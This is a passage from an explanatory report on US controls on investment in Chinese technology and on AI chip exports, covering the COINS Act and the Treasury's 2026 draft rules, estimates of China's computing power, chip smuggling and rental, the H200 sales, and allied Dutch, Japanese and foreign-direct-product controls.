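| British fund with an American parent | May invest; the parent must notify | The parent must take all reasonable steps to stop the deal |
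| Wholly British fund | No American duty | No American duty |

Few large funds are as purely British as the third one. If one of its partners were an American citizen, that partner could not "knowingly direct" a deal that would be illegal for an American, so they would have to stay out of the decision on the larger model. If an American university had put $5 million into the fund, its investment would exceed the $2 million limit, so the university would want a written promise that its money will not go to Hangzhou.

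HSF Kramer, a law firm, gives a more complicated example. An American buys into a Qatari company whose British subsidiary has a joint venture in Chile with a Chinese AI firm. If the American gains majority control of the Qatari company, the British subsidiary makes no difference. The purchase may technically fall outside the current rule because the venture already exists, but HSF Kramer advises asking the Treasury first.

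### The COINS Act

The COINS Act has put the programme into statute, so ending it early would in effect take an act of Congress, according to Cleary Gottlieb, whereas a president can revoke an executive order alone. The COINS Act expires after seven years.

The act adds two fields to the original three: hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, including supercomputers, which the existing rule covers only in part. It also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolás Maduro" to the countries of concern. Adding these countries changes little, because American sanctions already restrict investment there, and Maduro has since lost power.

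Congress also ordered changes to how the Treasury runs the programme. Investors must be able to ask confidentially whether a deal would break the rules, though the answer will not bind the Treasury. The act provides for a public database of Chinese and other firms in the listed technologies, and directs the Treasury to work with allied governments on similar rules. It authorises up to $150 million, but Egan and colleagues note that the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff. That is a small budget for checking private investments across the Chinese technology industry.

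The Treasury has to issue final regulations within 450 days of the act, by 13 March 2027. Until then Part 850 remains in force.

### The Treasury's proposal of October 2026

The Treasury released its draft, the proposed Part 851, on 22 October 2026. The draft goes much further than Egan and colleagues had expected, largely because of choices the Treasury made itself. They had thought the act would mostly lead the Treasury to codify the old rules.

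The biggest change is to the AI rules. The Treasury would drop all three training thresholds and ban American investment in any covered company that develops any AI system. The draft says "super intelligence" instead of AI because President Trump ordered agencies in September to use that term. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) explains that the term includes ordinary software that makes predictions. The American fund in the example could no longer invest in the Hangzhou company, however small the company's model. The American parent of the British fund would have to try to stop that deal too.

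The Treasury's reason for a total ban is that no single measure of computing now separates advanced models from the rest. DeepSeek V3, for example, was far more capable than the old limits implied. But a total ban is crude, because it would treat a company that trains software to sort parcels the same as one that builds a rival to the leading American models. It would also forbid deals like Amidi's, which needed only a form in 2025. Congress told the Treasury to choose the least burdensome option that would achieve its aims, so businesses could fairly ask why requiring notification of small AI deals would not be enough.

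The definition of developing AI would also be broad. According to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026), it could cover a company that extends a model's abilities, for instance by building software that lets the model carry out tasks on its own, but might not cover one that only uses somebody else's finished product.

The Treasury also proposes to ban US investment in much of Chinese biotechnology, which the act does not name but lets the Treasury add. Mayer Brown's *Treasury Releases Proposed Rule To Implement COINS Act* (2026) lists gene-sequencing technology, brain-computer interfaces, laboratory automation and the use of biological systems to produce medicines and biofuels. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start by asking for notifications in this field, to learn where the risks were. Its *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) notes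 that most of the proposed bans have no technical limits.

Other parts of the draft would:

- ban investment in Chinese high-bandwidth memory, radiation-hardened chips and the optical components that link AI servers;
- extend the quantum ban to software and algorithms;
- ban investment in hypersonic systems, their engines, fuels and test facilities, and require notice for certain materials and sensors that they could use;
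- require notice for the fast connections that join processors in high-performance computers;
- turn notifiable deals into banned ones if the target, or an affiliate, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies;
- require Americans who direct notifiable deals for foreign companies to notify the Treasury themselves.

The last change would affect an American partner in a wholly British fund. At present, that partner only has to avoid banned deals. Under the draft, the partner could help to buy into a Chinese maker of ordinary chips but would have to report the purchase. To stay out of a deal, the partner would also have to do more than skip the vote, since Dechert notes that making recommendations, negotiating or working on the documents could count as directing it.

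The draft would give investors some relief. National Law Review mentions a $50,000 minimum for notification, exceptions for bank lending and underwriting, and the removal of criminal penalties from the regulations. The minimum would not help anyone invest in AI, because it applies only to notification and the draft bans all AI investments.

The new rules would not apply to earlier deals, but investors still have reason to consider the rules in advance, because a start-up usually needs several rounds of funding. An American fund that lawfully bought shares in 2026 might not be able to take part in the next round.

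### The Treasury and the chip rule of November 2026

The Treasury now also influences export controls. Rhodium Group says Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has played a critical role in shaping AI policy, and his department helped to draft BIS's November rule on renting chips. BIS credited the department as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the rule the Office of Investment Security wrote.

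Both projects address the problem that a Chinese business can operate through a company registered elsewhere. The chip rule applies to foreign companies with an ultimate parent in China. The Treasury's draft would cover a company if Chinese persons control or direct it by any means, or if its main business activities are in China, wherever it is formally headquartered. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) warns that investors will have to look more closely at where a company's managers are and where it really operates.

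### How much American money is involved?

The most detailed count of American investment in Chinese AI companies covers 2015 to 2021, before the programme began. In 2023 Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 2,299 investment deals in those years. American investors took part in 401 of them, or about 17%. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, 37% of all the money in the sample. The Americans contributed only part of the $40.2 billion, because most funding rounds have several investors.

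In February 2024 the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that five American venture capital firms had invested more than $3 billion in Chinese companies in critical technologies. One of the five, Walden International, was an early investor in SMIC, which now makes Huawei's AI chips.

American venture investment in China fell from about $33 billion in 2021 to under $10 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook, a data company. Beijing had clamped down on its own technology companies, and Chinese start-ups were finding it harder to list in New York. The Treasury's outbound programme began three years after the peak, so it could not have caused that fall, although the debate in Congress may have made some investors cautious.

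The Treasury has since received about 100 notifications in 21 months, all for chips and AI, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is nearly five a month, about the same rate as the AI deals that CSET counted. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Treasury's includes chips and leaves out exempt deals, and several investors in the same round may each have to file. The notifications show that American money still reaches these industries, but not how many investors gave up on a Chinese deal because of the rule.

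### Benchmark and Manus

The best-known test of the rule was a $75 million investment in Manus, a Chinese company whose AI agent could carry out tasks such as research and booking travel. Benchmark, a Californian venture firm, led the investment in April 2025. Manus was then based in Beijing, and the Chinese technology company Tencent was already an investor. By May the Treasury had reportedly contacted Benchmark about the deal, according to Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025).

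Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rule did not apply, because Manus built its product on other companies' models instead of training its own. Manus soon moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Rhodium Group says the Treasury then struggled to justify its review. Under the October draft, software that turns a model into an agent could count as AI development, and a company could not avoid the rule just by moving its formal headquarters.

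In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, and Chinese regulators then examined the sale. American investment had helped to draw a promising company and its engineers away from China, which worried Beijing. One case does not prove much, but this one does not fit the usual argument for the controls very well, because a ban on early investment would also block this way of drawing companies out of China.

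### Could China replace the money?

Critics of the programme argue that China does not need American capital. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, which funded it. Even when relations between the two countries were easier, five out of six investments in Chinese AI companies had no American investor, by CSET's count.

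The Treasury replies with Biden's argument that American investors bring help and prestige as well as money. The argument is plausible for a start-up with twenty employees, but much less convincing for a company the size of Huawei.

Some of these advantages have already moved to China. Sequoia Capital, one of the most successful American venture firms, split off its Chinese business in 2023 while Congress was investigating such investments. The Chinese firm, now called HSG, kept its staff and contacts, and invested in Manus before Benchmark did. An American ban can stop Sequoia from making similar deals, but it cannot remove HSG's ability to pick and advise start-ups.

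Investors from other countries can also replace American ones. Rhodium Group reports a particular worry about medicines, where European drug companies could keep buying into Chinese research that was closed to American companies. The controls would then take business from American firms without depriving the Chinese companies of much. This is a strong objection to the United States acting alone, but a weaker one if the other main sources of experienced venture capital adopt similar rules.

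## Have the export controls slowed China?

The controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China. It is harder to say how much they have slowed Chinese AI, because nobody knows how fast it would have developed without them.

Comparing the years before and after the first chip rule of October 2022 can mislead, because ChatGPT came out less than two months later and companies everywhere began to want more AI chips. For example, the figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 article in a newsletter about Chinese technology, imply that Chinese firms legally bought about two and a half times as much Nvidia computing power in the year after the rule as in the two years before it. They bought the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rule.

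Comparing China with the United States has a different problem, because Chinese AI firms have less money. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese firms would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even if trade had been unrestricted. Since 2025 Beijing has also limited imports of American chips for its own reasons.

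The most convincing evidence therefore comes from shortages that analysts can trace to one controlled item, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### How much computing power China has

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip with the same total processing performance as the H200. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, counts as roughly three-quarters of an H100. The H20 counts as only 0.15, although ChinaTalk thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. The unit is therefore a better guide to how well a chip trains models than to how well it runs them.

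ChinaTalk counted the chips that Chinese firms could use, by source:

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
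| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague who estimated the total from the computing that Chinese models need got nearly the same figure. ChinaTalk still warns that outsiders cannot know the total precisely, and claims only that its estimate is right within a factor of ten.

The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so China had access to about 14% of the total, or 9% without the chips it rented abroad. This fits Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had gone to China, including chips that China makes itself, and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI, so the two estimates are not fully independent. In a narrower count that left out smuggled chips, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing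 power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time.

In late 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other newly restricted countries had been bringing in 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue, which is a rough guide to what China's share would have been without the controls. A fall from there to between 5 and 10% is large, but the share would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway, because American technology companies have since spent so much on data centres.

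The gap is even wider between the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger's computers draw about 170 megawatts, while H200s would need a little over 100 to provide the same computing power. China can generate the extra electricity, so the higher power use is more of a cost to Huawei than a barrier.

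### Chips made in China

Chinese production of AI chips has grown quickly under the controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Huawei made 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

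However, Nvidia is far ahead. Epoch AI expects it to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, each about seven times as powerful on paper as Huawei's. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the end of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei, it would reach only 6%. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100.

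The clearest effect of any American control is the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds Huawei back more than any other shortage. Hardly anyone in China makes HBM, and Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the control took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI thinks that was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The control worked, but the stockpile delayed its effect by nearly two years. Of this year's 1.5 million Ascends, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which limits the tasks they do well, and most of the rest depend on leftover or smuggled Korean stacks. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

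China is narrowing the gap in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, its largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use 100,000 a month in 2028. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which chips are cut.) In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

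By then, the older control on lithography machines should matter more. ASML cannot sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to SMIC, so SMIC prints fine patterns with older machines in several passes, and the extra passes create more chances for a defect. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the Taiwanese process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

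Defects matter most for large chips. If a factory's wafers had 0.3 fatal defects per square centimetre, about 14% of 665-square-millimetre chips would be free of them, compared with about 30% of 400-square-millimetre chips. Huawei built the 910C from two pieces of silicon of roughly the larger size and the 950 from two of the smaller. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller pieces because the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whereas TSMC made many of the pieces used in the 910C. A teardown of the 910C also found Korean memory. Much of China's apparent progress up to 2025 therefore depended on foreign parts.

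Forecasts like these deserve some caution, since Washington has underestimated Chinese chipmakers before. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cited a 2025 Financial Times report that Huawei had three chip factories under construction, whose combined capacity would exceed SMIC's output on comparable lines. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, with 384 in one existing system and up to 8,192 in the next. But Epoch AI calculates that, even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make only 12 to 18% as much in 2030 as Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

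Chinese AI companies mostly use domestic chips to run models rather than train them. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and has no current plans to train on them. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI (2026) studied 1,604 job advertisements and concluded that Chinese laboratories often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main stage of training a large one. There are exceptions, such as Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which says it trained an image generator entirely on domestic chips.

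### How far Chinese models trail

China's best models are much closer to America's than its chip factories are to Nvidia's suppliers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind.

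The gap is wider in hacking, which worries Washington more than most skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model in its cybersecurity tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Earlier that year, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

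*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. The analysis found the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

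None of these figures isolates the effect of the chip controls. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind, although Amazon has no shortage of chips. A company can trail the leaders because it has weaker researchers, started later or keeps its best work private. The comparison also covers only released models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones.

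Still, the size of the gap suggests that the controls have not crippled Chinese AI. Epoch AI found open models about three months behind on average in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. Together with Raschka's figure, this suggests that the gap has stayed about the same for more than a year, while China's share of the world's computing power has been falling. Followers can read published research, learn from the leaders' answers and avoid the experiments that failed. They also need fewer chips to match one model than to serve hundreds of millions of people or run thousands of experiments at once. Supporters of the controls could fairly argue that benchmark scores don't measure most of what computing power is used for. But if the Chinese army wanted only one capable model, it could apparently get it about three months after the Americans.

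### Smuggled and rented chips

Some of China's success depends on American chips that the controls were meant to keep out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total computing power. The 90% confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

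Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many chips had been smuggled into China. It first added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations to have left legal supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases made up about nine-tenths of this, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. It then guessed, partly from evidence on tax evasion, that about 25% of smuggling is detected. It considered a range of 10 to 80%, which explains much of the uncertainty in the result. This method gave an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sells, and gave about 700,000.

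ChinaTalk's 452,000 and the Center for a New American Security's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone are in a similar range. But all three estimates use the same method of counting sellers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 figure from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single case.

Trade statistics provide evidence that does not depend on informants. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. Customs officials' mistakes could also account for some of the gap, though they would have to be large.

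The largest leak in the controls, according to ChinaTalk, is chips rented abroad, about a million H100-equivalents, mostly in South-East Asia. Such rentals were legal until BIS restricted them in November 2026. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection seems weak, because the chips in a training run need to be close to each other, not to the engineers.

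A November 2026 study found evidence that Chinese developers have been using the banned chips. Unemployment Labs, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined the published weights of Chinese models. A model's weights start as random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive training. The starting pattern depends partly on how many processing cores the GPU has, which differs between Nvidia's Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell generation (including the B200).

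The researchers found Blackwell patterns in six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The researchers also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

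That makes the identification of the chips fairly strong, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law. Mahadik (2026) points out in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the companies may have rented the chips in a country where Nvidia could sell them. The researchers say their evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". They also estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each took thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, but said they were not confident in those numbers. In July the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers and using others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, but officials published no technical evidence.

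One of the six models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only 93 days behind the leaders. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what China could do with its own chips, and nobody has yet seen how Chinese laboratories would do if the controls worked as Washington intended. The rental rule may provide a first test in 2027, although Chinese firms can keep using the chips they already have.

### What the controls have cost American companies

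In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, including economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by more than market movements would explain, reducing their combined value by about $130 billion. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell. The suppliers became more likely to cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no evidence that they moved their supply chains to the United States or friendly countries.

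Those results predate the height of the AI boom, and Nvidia's value has since risen by far more than $130 billion. But in the spring of 2025 the company took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips that it suddenly could no longer sell to China. It eventually lost its whole market share there because of the freeze, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers are already waiting for the company's newest chips (The Vanguard, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Her argument is sound as long as Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everybody, because it can sell another customer any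 chip that a Malaysian data centre may not buy for its Chinese tenants. If supply catches up with demand, the rule will cost Nvidia much more.

### The H200 sales

Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China are the closest thing to a test of what happens when Washington loosens a control. President Trump approved the sales in December 2025, and BIS set the licence terms in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Washington cleared 10 Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

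Beijing then held up the sales. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips to run their models. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were stored in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to two people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

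Those 600,000 chips have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, and nearly as much as smugglers are thought to have brought in by the end of 2025. By ChinaTalk's figures, admitting them would raise the computing power inside China by about a third. So over these months, the Chinese government kept out more American computing power than Huawei could easily replace.

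Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the American rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

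Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from its licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express points out that the figure is not for the H200 alone. It is also hard to reconcile with the stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would cost $18 billion at $30,000 each. The public reports do not make clear who owns those chips or whether Nvidia has already counted them as sales.

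On 17 November Kress announced that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China, and that its forecasts included none. The company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. It had several possible reasons. BIS had issued its rental rule the day before, and members of both parties in Congress were pressing Nvidia over China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of the exports, had left as chief executive the week before. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the deliveries before Nvidia stopped them.

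### Denial or dependence?

Two theories compete in Washington over how to treat finished chips.

Supporters of denial want China to have as little computing power as possible. They think the American lead comes from having more and better chips, and that every good chip sold to China shrinks it. Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, argued that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar case against selling China the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It said Huawei could not take the market Nvidia left, because the controls on chipmaking equipment stop it from making enough chips. It also expected Beijing to create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sold.

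Some people want to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology by selling them chips a generation or two behind the best. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Huang argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. According to Tom's Hardware, officials came to think that selling the H200, while holding back Blackwell and later chips, could slow China's push for independence and keep the American lead.

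The theory could plausibly work through software. Programmers write AI code for Nvidia's chips with a set of tools called CUDA, which has improved for years because demanding customers kept finding its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. If the controls force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips, their engineers will find the faults in CANN, Huawei will fix them, and its chips will become more useful to later customers. Epoch AI thinks this cycle is still at an early stage.

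The evidence supports the dependence theory for Chinese companies, which pay three times the old price for an H200 server, train their best models on Nvidia chips and go back to Nvidia when Huawei's chips prove inadequate. The theory is much less accurate about the Chinese government. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed its sale in the summer of 2025, and restricted the H200 after Washington allowed that too, while Huawei's forecast revenue rose by 60%. American sales cannot keep China dependent if Beijing decides how many chips may come in, and IFP was right to expect Beijing to favour Huawei in any case.

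The case for denying China chips has fared better on this point, but its supporters have to explain why China's best models are only about three months behind. Part of the answer is that Chinese laboratories still rent or smuggle Nvidia chips, which means the policy has not achieved what its supporters promised. This leakage also keeps China partly dependent on Nvidia, as opponents of denial want, because those laboratories keep writing their software for CUDA.

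The two theories disagree much less about chipmaking tools and memory. Selling China older chips works as a policy only if China cannot make equally good ones, so supporters of that policy also have reason to keep ASML's best machines and Korean HBM out of Chinese factories. The controls on tools and memory have the clearest measured effect, and Washington could not enforce them alone because the most important companies are Dutch, Japanese and Korean.

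## How does Washington bring its allies into line?

When one country controls exports alone, rival suppliers benefit. If a Japanese firm sells a Chinese factory an etching machine that an American firm is barred from selling, China gets its machine and the Japanese firm has more money to spend on research. CSIS reports that Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea" or from Europe.

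ASML's sales show how large the gap could be. Chinese customers accounted for about 15% of its equipment sales in 2022, the year of the first big American rule, and 40% in 2024, according to *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* in the Hindustan Times. Many of the machines were older models that no government had restricted, so much of this trade did not get around the controls. But by one estimate Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet, and some of them make advanced chips.

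US toolmakers got round the controls too. CSIS says they greatly expanded their factories abroad so that they could keep supplying China without breaking the letter of the law.

### The Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking tools

The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. One was due to go to a Chinese customer, and Washington could not block the sale because the machine contained too little American content. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the sale with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed and the machine never left, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece from a newsletter that supports Trump.

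In January 2023 the Biden administration reached a wider understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments. None of the three published the terms, and each ally then wrote its own rules. Since July 2023, Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection. Its rule doesn't name China, but it allows lighter procedures for exports to 42 friendly destinations, which don't include China.

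The Dutch rule took effect in September 2023 and covered some deposition tools and ASML's better DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i model upwards. These DUV machines differ from older models mainly in overlay, which measures how precisely a machine places one layer of a chip on top of another. The Dutch threshold was an error of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay matters a great deal to SMIC because when it prints a pattern in several passes, each pass must line up with the one before.

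That left out two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 Washington claimed the right to license their export to certain advanced Chinese factories. Eleven months later the Dutch extended their own rule to both models, and ASML told shareholders that the Dutch government would take over the licensing from the American one. The United States had the restrictions it wanted, and the Netherlands had regained the power to decide on a Dutch company's exports.

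Other gaps remained. The Dutch and Japanese rules mostly work from lists of machines, whereas an American supplier must also check what the factory makes before shipping an unlisted item such as a pump. Allied companies could also keep repairing machines they could no longer sell. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (June 2026), the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may. Both keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate tools and replace parts. Servicing in China can provide up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income, so the American firms see this gap as unfair as well as unsafe.

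Some experts think China's advanced tools would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this, because the engineers are mostly Chinese, hired locally by ASML and Tokyo Electron, and could do the same job for another employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace. DUV machines regularly need new lasers, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton, although RSLaser, a Beijing company, might be able to supply them instead. A servicing ban would therefore probably delay China's chipmaking and reduce its output, but it is unlikely to shut the factories.

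### The foreign direct product rule

American export law has long covered foreign goods that contain enough American parts, usually more than 25% of the value. The foreign direct product rule also covers some foreign goods with no American parts, if they are made using American technology or software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists twelve versions of the rule, whose targets include Huawei, Russia, Iran and Chinese supercomputers. Each version combines an American input (software or technology, meaning know-how), a foreign product and a destination or buyer. A foreign product qualifies if it, or an essential machine in the factory that made it, is the direct result of that input. A machine that only tests the goods can count as essential.

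Huawei is the best-known case. It designed its chips in China and had TSMC make them in Taiwan, so they never passed through the United States. But TSMC relied heavily on American machines, which allowed the first Trump administration to use the rule in 2020 to stop it from making chips that Huawei had designed. BIS applied the same reasoning to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, since Samsung and SK Hynix also make their chips with American equipment.

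That month BIS also extended the rule to chipmaking tools, with a new kind of link to the United States: a chip inside the tool. Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell an etching machine to a factory in Shanghai. It would work through these steps:

1. **The product.** The machine is an advanced type on BIS's list.
2. **The American input.** The machine's control unit contains a chip from a Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment. The seller can hardly avoid this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) found American tools so common in chip factories that the bureau treats any machine with even one chip in it as suspect until the seller resolves the doubt.
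3. **The destination.** The seller knows that the machine is going to China.
4. **The exemptions.** South Korea is not an exempt country.

The company therefore needs an American licence, even if nobody in the United States was involved in the sale. A second new rule covers a much longer list of tools if the buyer is a Chinese company that BIS has specially marked on the Entity List.

CSIS points out that this reasoning could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool in the world, including one that a Chinese firm builds entirely from Chinese chips. The rule works on companies in allied countries, which risk fines, seizure of their assets and the loss of American technology if they break it. Washington does not expect Chinese firms to obey.

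BIS exempted tools shipped from 33 countries. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) reproduces the list, which includes Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and all but two members of the EU. BIS exempted these countries because their governments belong to international control regimes and have the legal power to restrict the important tools themselves. Britain and Estonia are therefore exempt even if they have not copied every American control. Other countries can earn similar treatment by controlling the same tools and applying the same licensing policy.

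That cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement too. American officials told CSIS that leaving South Korea out gave Seoul a reason to join the arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS thinks Seoul might prefer to stay outside it, because if Washington forbids a sale, the South Korean government doesn't have to, and China has less reason to retaliate against South Korea.

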